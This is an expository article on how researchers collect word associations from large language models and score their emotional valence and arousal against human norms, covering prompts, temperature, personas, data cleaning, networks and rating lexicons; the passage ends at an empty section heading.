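# Emotional polarity and bias in the word associations of large language models

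## Word associations and the emotional tone of words

A word association is a word that comes to mind when a person reads or hears another word. Someone who reads *jail* may think of *prison*, *bars* or *thief*. Someone who has played a lot of Monopoly may think of *free*, from the "Get Out of Jail Free" card. Psychologists call a word like *jail* the cue and each word a person gives in reply a response.

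The emotional tone of a response can differ sharply from that of its cue. *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013) quotes ratings from an older study in which people scored words from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant). *Jail* was rated 1.91 and *free* 8.25, so a person who answers *jail* with *free* gives a response rated more than six points higher than the cue. If most people answered *jail* with words like *free*, its associations would be pleasant even though the word itself is not.

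Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do the same exercise. Researchers give a model a cue, record the words it produces and compare their tone with that of the words people gave. This shows whether the model's associations are more negative, more positive or more extreme than people's, and for which cues. Some researchers have built tables of model responses to compare with the human ones.

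### The free-association task

In a free-association task, participants give the first word or few words, of any kind, that a cue brings to mind. The English scientist Francis Galton described the earliest recorded version, with himself as the only participant, in *Psychometric Experiments* (1879). He wrote 75 words on separate sheets of paper and laid each one under a book, so that he could read it only by leaning forward. He started a stopwatch when he saw the word, stopped it when about two ideas had come to him, and wrote the ideas down. He went through the list four times, about a month apart, in England and abroad.

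The four rounds produced 505 ideas, but only 289 different ones, and 29 of those came up in every round. Galton could date 124 of the different ideas, and 39% of these came from his boyhood and youth. These early ideas were the most likely to recur. A quarter of them came up in all four rounds, while none of the ideas from recent events did. Galton had expected more variety, and he expected that anyone else who repeated the experiment would produce a very different list.

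Handley (2023), in *Using Word Association to Understand the Mental Lexicon*, traces the later history of word association research to Kent and Rosanoff, who observed in 1910 that adults often give the same response to a cue and used this regularity to compare psychiatric patients with other people. Later researchers pooled the answers of many participants into association norms, tables of how often each response followed each cue. For some cues, nearly everyone gives the same response. In the University of South Florida norms, which have about 5,000 cues and one response per person, more than 90% of people answered *left* with *right*. Responses to most cues vary far more.

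*The Small World of Words* (De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) describes the volunteer project that produced the largest English norms now in general use. Between 2011 and 2018, the researchers collected responses from 88,722 people, recruited through social media, e-mail and university websites. Each volunteer saw 14 to 18 cues, one at a time, and typed the first three words that came to mind. The researchers told them to respond to the cue itself and ignore their previous responses. Volunteers could also mark a cue as unknown, or stop after one or two words. After removing participants with too many unusable answers and merging British and American spellings, the team kept about 12,200 cues, with 100 people for each.

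Asking for three responses reveals associations that a single dominant answer would hide. When the cue is *brewery*, 85% of first responses are *beer*, so first responses alone show little else about the word. The drawback is that one response can prompt the next. For the cue *sun*, 13 of the 25 people who first wrote *moon* went on to write *star*, compared with 1 of 75 who first wrote something else. De Deyne and colleagues found strong evidence of such chaining in only about 1% of the sequences they checked, so it is a minor problem for the norms as a whole, though it can matter for a particular cue.

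The volunteers were unrepresentative of English speakers as a whole. Their average age was 36, 62% were women, and 81% were native speakers, with Americans the largest group. Among those who reported their education, most had a university degree. The data are also ageing. The October 2018 English release is still the current one in Small World of Words' list of datasets, *Research resources*. Comparing a 2026 model with these norms therefore means comparing it with mostly well-educated people who answered between 2011 and 2018. Other languages have newer data. In *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms*, Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues (2026) published responses to 5,877 German cues from 55 people each, and report that the project now collects associations in 20 languages.

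### Kinds of response

People can respond to the same cue word with different types of association. Linguists call a response paradigmatic if it could take the cue's place in a sentence. Paradigmatic responses include synonyms, antonyms (*black* and *white*), and members of the same category (*table* and *chair*). They have the same word class as the cue, so a noun follows a noun. Syntagmatic responses are words that occur alongside the cue. For example, *water* in reply to *holy* completes a stock phrase, and *sit* in reply to *chair* names what people do with one. A few responses are based only on sound, such as *bumpy* in reply to *lumpy*.

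Associations can also come from experience, and these can fall on either side of this grammatical division. Galton sorted his ideas into remembered words and names, sensory images, and small scenes that he acted out in his imagination. The word *abhorrence* made him picture Martha turning her head from the open grave in a painting of the raising of Lazarus. Aeschbach and colleagues print a sample trial in which the responses to the German word for *cold* are *wetness* and *winter*. These look more like memories of bad weather than continuations of a phrase.

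Word class is only a rough guide to how a person got from the cue to the response. Van Rensbergen, Storms and De Deyne (2015), in *Examining assortativity in the mental lexicon*, found that 57.5% of responses in the Dutch norms shared the word class of their cue. Some of these may be synonyms, antonyms or members of the same category, but others may be words that occur together, as two nouns can. *Table* and *chair* belong to the same category and also occur together. Osgood and colleagues, who proposed the paradigmatic and syntagmatic labels for word associations in 1954, expected many responses to fit both, but Handley points out that most later researchers forced each response into a single category. Handley tested a different division, between responses that come from language and responses that come from knowledge of the thing itself, and found more of the latter than expected.

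The emotional tone of a response depends partly on how the response is linked to the cue. A synonym usually keeps the cue's tone and an antonym often reverses it, while a phrase can bring in a word whose tone has little to do with the cue, as in the Monopoly card example. Respondents who favour antonyms will therefore produce a different average tone from those who favour synonyms, even if both groups feel the same way about everything the cues refer to. The average tone of a model's responses likewise depends partly on how often it gives antonyms or synonyms.

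### Valence, arousal and dominance

To measure how far the tone has shifted, researchers need numbers for individual words. The usual ones go back to the 1950s, when Osgood and colleagues had people rate words between pairs of opposites such as good and bad, heavy and light, or strong and weak. They then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many related ratings. Three dimensions stood out (Mohammad, 2025, *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*), and emotion researchers now call them valence, arousal and dominance.

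Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a word is. Arousal is how exciting or calming it is, whatever its valence. Dominance is how much power or control it suggests, so *fight* has higher dominance than *delicate*. Many descriptions of emotion use only valence and arousal, as the two axes of a map. Unpleasant words are on the left, pleasant ones on the right, exciting ones at the top and calming ones at the bottom. Buades-Sitjar, Planchuelo and Duñabeitia (2021), in *Valence, Arousal and Concreteness Mediate Word Association*, and Mohammad give examples for each corner.

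| | Unpleasant | Pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| **Exciting** | wrath, murderer | excited, party |
| **Calming** | melancholy, negligent | serene, flower |

A word's affective polarity is which side of neutral it falls on along the left-to-right axis, and how far from neutral it is. Warriner and colleagues found the same U-shape on this map as earlier studies, in which very pleasant and very unpleasant words are both more exciting than neutral ones. Dominance partly overlaps with pleasantness, since words that made people feel happy also tended to make them feel in control. This overlap was strong enough that the researchers doubted whether the three dimensions are independent.

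The numbers come from lexicons, which are long lists of words with scores that researchers compile from human judgements. Warriner and colleagues recruited 1,827 US residents for theirs through an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant rated about 350 words on one dimension, from 1 to 9. The first ten words covered the whole range to give participants a feel for the scale. For valence, these included *jail* and *free*. The researchers asked participants to work fast and report how they felt while reading each word. Most words received 18 to 30 usable ratings per dimension, and each word's score was the average of its ratings.

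In 9% of the completed lists, the ratings ran opposite to everyone else's, with words like *jail* rated as very happy. The researchers took this as a sign that the participant had read the scale backwards, so they reversed those ratings. People also agreed much more about valence than about arousal. When the researchers split the raters at random into two halves and compared the averages, the correlation was 0.91 for valence and 0.69 for arousal. A small difference in arousal between two sets of associations is therefore less reliable than an equally small difference in valence.

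Mohammad's lexicon is larger, with 55,001 English words and phrases scored from −1 to 1, and its raters answered a different question. They judged which feelings a word is often associated with, choosing the answer "that most English speakers will agree with". The two halves of the raters agreed almost perfectly on valence (0.99), perhaps partly because guessing the common view leaves less room for personal taste than reporting one's own reaction. The lexicon also combines two rating methods. About 20,000 of its words keep their scores from an earlier version. *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) produced those scores with best-worst scaling, in which raters picked the highest and lowest word from a small set. For the newer entries, raters judged one term at a time. Rescaling one lexicon to the range of another does not remove the difference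 between reporting one's own feelings and judging what most speakers would say.

### How closely responses follow the cue

With a lexicon and a set of norms, researchers can check whether pleasant cues draw pleasant responses. Van Rensbergen and colleagues did this for 665,461 pairs of Dutch cues and responses. The valence of the cue explained 31% of the variation in the valence of the responses, and this relationship disappeared when they matched responses to cues at random. People therefore tend to respond with words on the same side of neutral as the cue, though most of the variation has some other source. The arousal of the cue explained only 17% of the variation in the arousal of the responses.

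Buades-Sitjar and colleagues found the same tendency in English, Dutch and Spanish, using first responses only. The more people gave the same answer to a cue, the closer its valence tended to be to the cue's. Neither study establishes why. People may answer an unpleasant word with another unpleasant word because the feeling carries over, or only because words with related meanings tend to share a tone. Van Rensbergen and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. The data do provide a baseline for judging models. Human responses often drift from the tone of their cues, so drift in a model's responses is notable only if it differs from human drift in size or direction.

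### Language models and the meanings of "bias"

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or piece of a word in a huge amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then post-train it, typically on example conversations and judgements of its answers, to make it an assistant that follows instructions and avoids harmful replies.

When researchers call a language model's word associations biased, they may mean that the associations differ from people's. Bias is then measured against human norms, so a model that reproduced every human prejudice exactly would count as unbiased.

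Other studies measure bias as the distance from neutral, usually the midpoint of the rating scale. By this measure, people and the vocabulary they use are also biased. Warriner and colleagues found a slight positive lean, with 55% of their words scoring above the midpoint for valence, so a mildly pleasant set of associations may be normal.

In work on fairness, bias more often means unequal treatment of comparable groups, such as more unpleasant associations for one nationality than for another. This kind of bias is measured by the gap between the groups, not by their distance from the human average or the midpoint, and showing it also requires an argument that the groups are comparable.

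Whether a model counts as biased depends on whether its responses are compared with people's or its treatment of one group is compared with its treatment of another. Suppose that people's responses to the names of two nationalities have average valences of 6.5 and 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 9. A model that produces the same averages has no bias relative to people, but it treats the two groups unequally, by two points. Now suppose that its developers post-train it until both averages are 5, the neutral point. The model now treats the groups equally, but its averages differ from people's for both names. A psychologist who wanted the model to stand in for human participants would call that a new bias, while an employer who used it to sort job applications would consider it an improvement.

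## Collecting word associations from a language model

Researchers collect associations from a language model by sending it a short prompt containing a cue, recording the reply, and repeating the prompt many times. They then clean and count the replies much as they would with people's answers. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025) did this with the 12,282 English cues of the human Small World of Words norms in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*. They asked each of three models for three responses per cue and repeated every prompt 100 times, to match the 100 people who had answered each cue. The resulting public dataset, the LLM World of Words, is on the same scale as the human norms.

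The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Mistral and Llama are small open models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Claude is a commercial model from Anthropic. Newer models have replaced all three, but researchers still use the data. For example, *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (November 2026), a paper on gender associations, takes its model responses from this dataset.

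Each step of the procedure involves choices that can shift the emotional tone of the results, even when the model stays the same.

### The prompt

The prompt for the LLM World of Words gives the model an input word and the instruction to "write the first 3 words you associate to it". The answers must be as short as possible and separated by commas, with no other text. The prompt also includes an example, in which the input *sea* leads to *water*, *beach* and *sun*.

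An example like this shows the model the format, but it may also suggest what kind of word to give. *Beach* and *sun* are pleasant associations for *sea*, while *storm* and *drown* would have been equally good and might have led to darker responses to other cues. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) used a different example, with *bark*, *leash*, *pet*, *animal* and *cat* as responses to *dog*. *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon* (Xiao, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gave no example. None of the three teams tested whether the example affects the tone of the responses.

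Prompts also differ in whether they let the model decline to answer, as the human volunteers could. Abramski and colleagues' prompt does not, and in their processed data only 1.7% of Haiku's responses are missing, compared with 9.1% of the human responses. For a rare cue, the model's average tone can therefore be based on three full columns of words, while the human average is based only on answers from the few people who knew the cue. Xiao and colleagues allowed their models to write "unknown word", which is closer to what people could do.

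No prompt is obviously neutral. *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?* (Song, Feng et al., 2025) tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 on five tasks that measure agreement with human associations, such as producing the response that most people gave. Most of the models did slightly better with a detailed prompt containing several examples, and with reasoning switched on, so that the model wrote out intermediate steps before answering. But the best combination of settings varied with the task and the model. A difference in tone between a model and people is therefore more convincing if it remains when the prompt changes.

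### Asking for a rating as well

The LLM World of Words prompt elicits only words, so researchers have to measure their tone separately, usually with a lexicon of human ratings. Other researchers have the model rate the words too. In *Math anxiety and associative knowledge structure are entwined in psychology students*, Ciringione, Franchino and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o simulate Italian students. Each simulated student gave three associations for each of 40 cues and rated every cue and response from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). In *Cognitive networks reconstruct mindsets about STEM subjects and educational contexts*, Gariboldi, Franchino and colleagues (2026) used the same design with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In both studies, real students did the same tasks.

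Ratings of this kind can capture differences between people that a lexicon misses. A lexicon gives *challenge* a single score, but the word may be exciting to one student and threatening to another. However, asking for ratings may change the words themselves. If the prompt already includes the rating instructions, the model may produce more words that are easy to call good or bad, and its associations will then look more emotional than they would have after a request for words alone. Collecting the words first and asking for ratings in a separate request would avoid this.

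The simulated students also filled in a questionnaire about mathematics anxiety. If a model answers questions about anxiety first, anxious words become more likely later in the same conversation. Every simulated student did the association task and the ratings, so neither study can show whether the extra tasks changed the associations. This possible effect matters little when comparing the simulated students with the real ones, who had the same tasks, but it makes the results hard to compare with norms collected using only the association task.

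### Repeated runs and temperature

A language model writes its reply piece by piece, where a piece is a short word or part of a longer one. At each point it computes a score for every possible next piece. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one piece at random, which is why the same prompt can produce different replies. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest scores. The software divides every score by the temperature *T* before computing the probabilities:

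probability of a piece = e^(score/*T*) ÷ the sum of e^(score/*T*) over all possible pieces

Suppose that, at temperature 1, *sand* is four times as likely as *sun* to follow the cue *beach*. At temperature 0.5 it is 16 times as likely, and at temperature 2 it is twice as likely. At temperatures near zero, the model gives its top response almost every time. Some researchers also exclude unlikely pieces. Schiekiera and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and drew only from the most likely pieces that together made up 95% of the probability.

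A hundred runs of one model are a hundred draws from the same set of probabilities, not answers from a hundred different people. Further runs measure those probabilities more precisely without adding new respondents. Ciringione and colleagues gave the same cues to 70 real students and 300 simulated students per model, using the larger number to make up for the low variety of the models' answers. The extra runs can turn up more rare words, but they do not increase those words' share of the total.

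Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, measured how temperature affects the variety and typicality of models' first responses. Using the LLM World of Words procedure, they prompted three models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Qwen2.5 32B) with 490 cues from the human norms, 100 times per cue at each of four temperatures. They analyzed only the first response in each reply.

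Variety is the number of different first responses per cue. Typicality depends on how many people gave the same response. For each response, the researchers took the share of people who gave it, subtracted the average share for all the human responses to that cue, and divided by the standard deviation of those shares. A response scores above 0 if it is more popular than average. They averaged these scores over all the runs. The table shows variety first, followed by typicality in brackets. For humans, variety is 38.4 and typicality is 1.67.

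| Temperature | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.9 (1.62) | 1.5 (2.07) | 1.1 (2.60) |
| 1 | 14.5 (1.50) | 6.8 (1.81) | 1.4 (2.56) |
| 1.5 | 24.6 (0.97) | 16.5 (1.41) | 1.8 (2.52) |
| 2 | 33.8 (0.63) | 27.5 (1.00) | 2.6 (2.47) |

Raising the temperature made the responses more varied but less typical, and no setting matched people on both measures. Mistral came closest to human variety at temperature 2, but at that setting many of its responses were ones that few or no people had given. Qwen's responses hardly changed with temperature. At temperature 1 it answered *beach* with *sand* in all 100 runs, while 47% of people did so and the rest gave 29 other words. Its typicality is well above the human figure because it kept repeating the popular answer, so its responses resemble those of one typical person more than those of a population.

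Low variety in a model's responses can distort their emotional tone even if each response is one a person would give. Suppose 40 people out of 100 answer a cue with the same word, rated 8 on a 9-point scale, and the other 60 give various words with an average rating of 5. The human average is 6.2. A model that always gives the most popular answer will score 8, which looks like amplification, although the model has only left out the less popular answers. If the most popular answer is neutral, the same lack of variety will look like flattening.

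Temperature might also affect how much responses differ from the cue in emotional tone. Buades-Sitjar and colleagues found that popular human responses tend to be closer to the cue in valence, so the less typical responses at high temperatures may differ from it more. This remains a guess, because Rodriguez and colleagues did not score their responses for emotion. They found that temperature had little effect on how common or concrete the responses were relative to the cues, and it may have little effect on tone as well.

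Nobody can check this for the LLM World of Words, because the temperature used is unknown. Rodriguez and colleagues report that neither the paper nor the code gives it, and that they asked for it without success. Their own trials suggested that it was probably not the usual default of 1.

### Personas

Some prompts give the model a persona, a description of the person it should imitate. Researchers use personas partly in the hope of more varied responses, but the first experiment to test this on the full list of cues found that personas made responses less varied. In that experiment, reported in *LLM-Generated Word Association Norms*, the forerunner of the LLM World of Words, Abramski, Lavorati and colleagues (2024) collected two sets of responses from an early version of Mistral 7B. They gave the model only the cue for one set, and for the other they added the profile of a volunteer who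 had answered that cue in the human study, including details such as age and gender.

The profiles reduced the number of different responses from 43,993 to 32,792, while people gave 134,217. The share of missing responses rose from 4.5% to 13.2%, but this explains only part of the drop, because the total number of responses fell by only 9%, while the number of different ones fell by 25%. Nonsense rose from 0.75% to 4.32% of responses.

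The profiles also changed which words came up. Mistral's most frequent responses to *man* were *human*, *male* and *shirt* without profiles, and *car*, *work* and *job* with them. People most often answered *woman*, *human* and *male*. Abramski and colleagues observed that people tended to give words that could replace the cue, while Mistral tended to give words that occur alongside it. For *dog*, people most often answered *cat*, which was not among Mistral's ten most frequent responses with or without profiles. This tendency may explain part of any difference in tone between Mistral and people.

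Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B the age, gender, education, dialect and location of the volunteers the models were meant to imitate. Volunteers with a bachelor's degree gave more varied responses than those with a master's degree, but the models' responses showed no such difference. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a richer description might work better than a few demographic facts.

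In the two Italian studies, the researchers gave the model a student persona with a gender, age, year of study and socio-economic background. They told it to give answers that were "original, creative" and consistent with the student's characteristics, whereas they told the real students to answer as quickly as possible. Asking for originality discourages the obvious response and perhaps also the obvious emotional tone. A persona from a poor background may lead the model to produce gloomier words because it has learned a stereotype, regardless of what real students from poor families would write. Ciringione and colleagues revised their prompt several times because early versions produced incomplete answers or the same answers to every question. Some instruction to vary the replies may therefore have been necessary, but it makes the task less like free association.

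### Cleaning the responses

Abramski and colleagues cleaned the human and model responses for the LLM World of Words in the same way. They lowercased all text, removed *a*, *an*, *the* and *to* from the start of responses, corrected spelling and missing spaces, and changed British spellings to American ones. They also made plural nouns singular, which merged some cues and left 11,545. Then they gave each cue exactly 100 sets of responses by adding blanks where there were too few and sampling at random where there were too many. Finally, they deleted responses that repeated the cue or another word in the same set of three.

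Most of this is harmless for a study of emotion, but turning plurals into singulars would change *nerves*, which suggests anxiety, into *nerve*, which can mean courage. Blanks are a bigger concern if they are concentrated in certain cues. Llama 3 gave fewer than 100 replies for some cues, and if those cues were mostly unpleasant, its overall average would come out too positive.

The researchers left nonsense responses in the cleaned data because they found no systematic way to remove them. Mistral often responded with *input*, *output* and *association*, apparently copying the language of the prompt. *Input* is a sensible response to *feedback* but not to *monkey*, and a simple filter cannot distinguish the two cases. Such words carry little emotion, so leaving them in moves Mistral's averages towards neutral. The team had removed obvious nonsense with hand-made filters in the 2024 study,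 so the two sets of Mistral norms also differ in this respect.

Cleaning the responses cannot restore words that a model avoids. Xiao and colleagues found that *sex* was more prominent among people's responses and *computer* among the models'. They suspect that the developers' controls on vulgar content are partly responsible, but expect them to explain only a small part of the differences between models and people.

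### From responses to a network

To build an association network, researchers link each cue to its responses and weight each link by the number of times the response occurred. If 20 people answer *dog* with *cat*, the link from *dog* to *cat* has a weight of 20. Abramski and colleagues then ignored the direction of the links. Where two words were linked in both directions, they kept the larger weight, so if 25 people answered *cat* with *dog*, the single link between them has a weight of 25.

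They also filtered the network in three stages, removing words that are not in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary of English, then links with a weight of 1, and then any words no longer connected to the main body of the network. In a check that did not involve emotion, the filtered networks reproduced a well-known effect of related words on human reading speed, which suggests that they retain much of the ordinary meaning of words.

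Each of these decisions can alter the tone around a cue. If people answer *thief* with *jail*, ignoring direction makes *thief* a neighbour of *jail* even if nobody answered *jail* with *thief*. The dictionary filter removes phrases that have no WordNet entry, including some with strong emotional content, such as *violence against women*, a human response that Abramski and colleagues considered possibly valid. Removing links with a weight of 1 removes typing errors, but also private memories like most of those that Galton recorded.

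The last decision is how to weight the responses. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* weights each response by how often it occurred, so a response from 47 people counts 47 times as much as a response from one. Analyses of a cue's semantic frame often count each linked word once, which gives rare responses far more influence. The two methods could put a cue's associations on different sides of neutral if the cue has one dominant neutral response and several rare unpleasant ones.

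### Are models less varied than people?

The figures in The LLM World of Words suggest that Mistral and Haiku give less varied associations than people, as is often said of language models in general. For Llama 3, the figures depend on when the associations are counted.

| | People | Mistral | Llama 3 | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different responses | 116,640 | 41,369 | 105,367 | 15,275 |
| Words in network before filtering | 116,640 | 42,073 | 105,777 | 17,679 |
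| Words in network after filtering | 24,308 | 20,339 | 38,987 | 15,596 |
| Links after filtering | 317,344 | 199,103 | 546,866 | 64,599 |
| Share of model's words not in human network | | 19% | 47% | 8% |
| Share of model's links not in human network | | 51% | 81% | 24% |

Before filtering, people gave almost three times as many different responses as Mistral, nearly eight times as many as Haiku and slightly more than Llama 3. After filtering, Llama 3's network has 60% more words than the human one. The filters kept 71% of Llama 3's links but only 27% of the human ones. A link survives if it occurs at least twice. Unusual human responses tend to come from one person each, so they are removed, while a model can repeat an unusual response in several of its 100 runs.

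Llama 3's larger network does not show that its associations vary in a more human way. Nearly half of its words are missing from the human network, as are 81% of its links between words that appear in both networks. Some of these links may be sensible associations that the filter removed from the human network because only one person gave them. Others may be poor associations between real English words, which the dictionary filter cannot catch. Network size is also an imprecise measure of variety because it includes the cues, which the researchers supplied. Cues account for up to 11,545 of the 15,596 words in Haiku's network.

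The ranking of the models by variety also differs between studies. In the LLM World of Words, Llama 3 gave two and a half times as many different responses as Mistral, but Rodriguez and colleagues found more variety in Mistral at every temperature they tried. They used uncompressed versions of the models, fewer cues and only first responses. The temperature used for the LLM World of Words is unknown, and this may account for much of the disagreement. Variety depends on a model's settings as well as the model, so a figure reported without the settings means little.

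Counting different responses over all cues can also give a different ranking from counting them per cue. At temperature 2, Mistral produced 9,749 different first responses across Rodriguez and colleagues' 490 cues, compared with 9,175 from people, but it gave fewer per cue than people did. Schiekiera and colleagues collected five associations for each of 5,000 nouns, in 126 runs on each of eight open models. In their data, Llama 3.1 8B gave more different words per cue than Mistral 7B (25.6 against 19.8) but fewer overall (15,395 against 18,728), because it used the same words for many different cues. For emotional tone, such repetition matters more than a low total, because a model that gives the same pleasant words for many cues will make unrelated cues look alike.

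The best support for the common claim that models' responses are less varied than people's comes from cue-by-cue comparisons by Rodriguez and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues measured the entropy of the responses to each cue, which is high when answers are spread evenly over many words and low when a few words dominate. It was about 2.9 bits lower for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B than for people, roughly the difference between 7 equally common responses and 50. Both models had personas and ran at their default temperatures, 1 and 0.6 respectively. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that larger models are less varied, which would fit this result, but they tested only one larger model, and it came from a different developer.

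### Agreement by topic and the age of the data

A model's word associations can be as varied as people's and still differ from them on controversial topics. *Evaluating language model alignment with free associations* (Wulff, Hussain and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo's associations with about 3.7 million responses from the English Small World of Words project. Agreement varied between categories of cue and was poor for controversial topics such as religion and nationality. The model also represented some demographic groups, such as men and women, better than others. The published account is a one-page abstract without agreement scores, and it doesn't show how poor the agreement was or whether the model's responses were more or less pleasant than people's. GPT-4 Turbo is also long out of date.

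All the large sets of model associations share this problem of age. Schiekiera and colleagues' data, published in 2026, are the newest, but their eight models date from 2023 to 2025 and have at most 14 billion parameters. Given the same prompt, these models varied widely in how many different words they produced, from 12,231 for Google's Gemma 2 9B to 32,203 for Essential AI's Rnj-1. No comparable norms from a model released in 2026 appear to be public. Repeating the LLM World of Words procedure on a current model would take about 1.2 million requests.

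## Scoring words and associations for emotion

### Mean response valence

Counting the responses to a cue shows what people or a model associate with it. To find out how pleasant those associations are, researchers look up a valence rating for each response and average the ratings, giving more weight to responses that occur more often. For a cue *c*, the average is

V(*c*) = sum over all responses *r* of p(*r*|*c*) × v(*r*)

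Here p(*r*|*c*) is the share of responses to the cue *c* that are the word *r*, and v(*r*) is the valence rating of *r*. The result is the cue's mean response valence.

Suppose people give only four different responses to the cue *exam*, and the lexicon has no entry for one of them. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Response | Share of responses | Rating (1 to 9) | Share × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
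| test | 0.40 | 4.0 | 1.60 |
| school | 0.25 | 6.0 | 1.50 |
| success | 0.15 | 8.0 | 1.20 |
| panic attack | 0.20 | none | unknown |

The weighted ratings add up to 4.30, but the rated responses make up only 80% of the total. The simplest remedy is to divide by 0.80, which gives a mean of 5.4, just on the pleasant side of the midpoint. If new raters then give *panic attack* a 1.5, it adds 0.30 to the sum, and the mean over all responses is 4.6, on the unpleasant side. Leaving out that one response had raised the mean by 0.8 points and reversed the polarity of the cue's associations.

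Dividing by the rated share means assuming that the missing responses are, on average, as pleasant as the rest. Without that assumption, the data only give a range for the mean. The mean for *exam* would be 4.5 if *panic attack* had the lowest possible rating and 6.1 if it had the highest. On a scale from 1 to 9, the width of the range is eight times the unrated share, so even an unrated share of 5% leaves a range of 0.4 points.

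Gaps like this are hard to avoid because the cleaned human norms contain more than eight times as many different responses as Warriner and colleagues' lexicon has words. Most of the unrated responses are probably rare, but they are unlikely to be a random sample, since phrases, slang and names are missing more often than ordinary words. The gaps may also differ between people and models. If a model mostly gives common words, the lexicon will cover nearly all of its responses, while people's more unusual responses are left out of their average. A comparison is easier to trust if it reports the share of unrated responses for both people and models. A larger lexicon also helps, and Mohammad's includes phrases.

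Even with complete ratings, the mean doesn't show how spread out the responses are. A cue has a mean of 5 whether every response is neutral or half are rated 8 and half 2. Some researchers use other summaries. Studies of school subjects often report frame valence, the most common valence label in a cue's semantic frame. Some work on social groups regresses the valence of words on the activation they receive in a simulated association network.

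### Human ratings and the model's own ratings

The ratings in the formula can come from a human lexicon or from the model that gave the responses. The mean of human ratings estimates how pleasant people would find the model's words, so it suits a study of how a chatbot's language might affect its readers. If the model is standing in for a participant who has opinions about the words, the mean of its own ratings matters more, because it describes how the model evaluates them.

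A lexicon and a model can score the same word differently because the lexicon rates each word on its own. *Trip* is pleasant if it means a holiday, but in reply to *stairs* it probably means a fall. A model that rates the word in the same conversation can take the cue into account. The model may also use the scale differently from people, for example by avoiding the middle.

The wording of the question also affects what a model's rating means. The German prompt in *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* asks how "a person" feels when reading the word, so the model predicts people's reactions. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) first asked models how strongly they experienced words through the senses, and the models replied that they had no body. The researchers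 then asked how "human beings" experience the words, and did the same for emotion. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) kept the original wording for arousal and asked the model how it felt while reading each word. A model may answer both kinds of question by drawing on what people have written. But a researcher studying how a model's evaluations differ from people's should not ask it to predict what people would say.

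Comparing a model's ratings of its own words with people's ratings of theirs combines two differences. If M stands for the model and H for people, the gap between their mean response valences is

V<sub>M</sub>(*c*) − V<sub>H</sub>(*c*) = sum of [p<sub>M</sub>(*r*|*c*) − p<sub>H</sub>(*r*|*c*)] × v<sub>H</sub>(*r*) + sum of p<sub>M</sub>(*r*|*c*) × [v<sub>M</sub>(*r*) − v<sub>H</sub>(*r*)]

The first sum is the part of the gap that comes from choosing different words, with people's ratings applied to both sets. The second is the part that comes from rating the same words differently. Scoring both sets with one human lexicon removes the second part.

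People and GPT-4 can give the same words very different valence ratings. *Using AI to replicate human experimental results* (2025) compared their ratings of verbs of motion. For slow verbs such as *drag* and *creep*, used in a physical sense, the average valence was 4.56 for people and 3.14 for GPT-4. If both answered a cue with exactly these verbs, equally often, and each set of answers were scored with its own source's ratings, GPT-4's associations would appear 1.42 points more negative.

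### How closely models' ratings match people's

Several teams have asked models to rate words that people had already rated. Xu and colleagues used the Glasgow norms, in which 829 people from the University of Glasgow community rated 5,553 English words on valence, arousal, dominance and other properties. They also used the Lancaster norms, which record how strongly people connect words with each sense and with parts of the body. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) used ANEW, an older list of about 1,000 words rated by psychology students.

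The table gives correlations between sets of ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Only the last row comes from Ogg and colleagues.

| Ratings compared | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and Glasgow norms | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 and Glasgow norms | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro and Glasgow norms | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 and a second set of human norms | 0.88 | 0.43 |
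| Glasgow norms and the second set of human norms | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o and ANEW | 0.90 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's valence ratings agreed with the Glasgow norms as closely as another group of people's did. For arousal, its correlation with the Glasgow norms was only 0.64, but the two sets of human norms agreed no better with each other. GPT-4's correlation with the second set was much lower (0.43), so the Glasgow result alone doesn't show that it rates arousal as people do. For dominance, its correlation with the Glasgow norms was 0.63. Agreement was generally lower for the senses and lower still for bodily actions.

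Xu and colleagues also found that, for valence, arousal and dominance, GPT-4's ratings agreed with one person's ratings better, on average, than two people's ratings agreed with each other. Each person's ratings have their own quirks, and a rating close to the group average will be fairly close to most of them. The result therefore does not mean that GPT-4 understands a person's feelings better than another person would.

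In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, six of them open models with between 3 and 11 billion parameters, on the same two collections. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini matched people's ratings best overall, and most of the models had room for improvement. The researchers also compared two ways of obtaining a rating. The first takes the most probable number. The second multiplies each number on the scale by its probability and adds the results, so a model that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 6 gets a rating of 6.6 instead of 7. The second method generally agreed better with people's ratings. Kriegmair and Wulff found a similar benefit from averaging five random answers instead of taking the single most likely one.

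### Why arousal results vary so much

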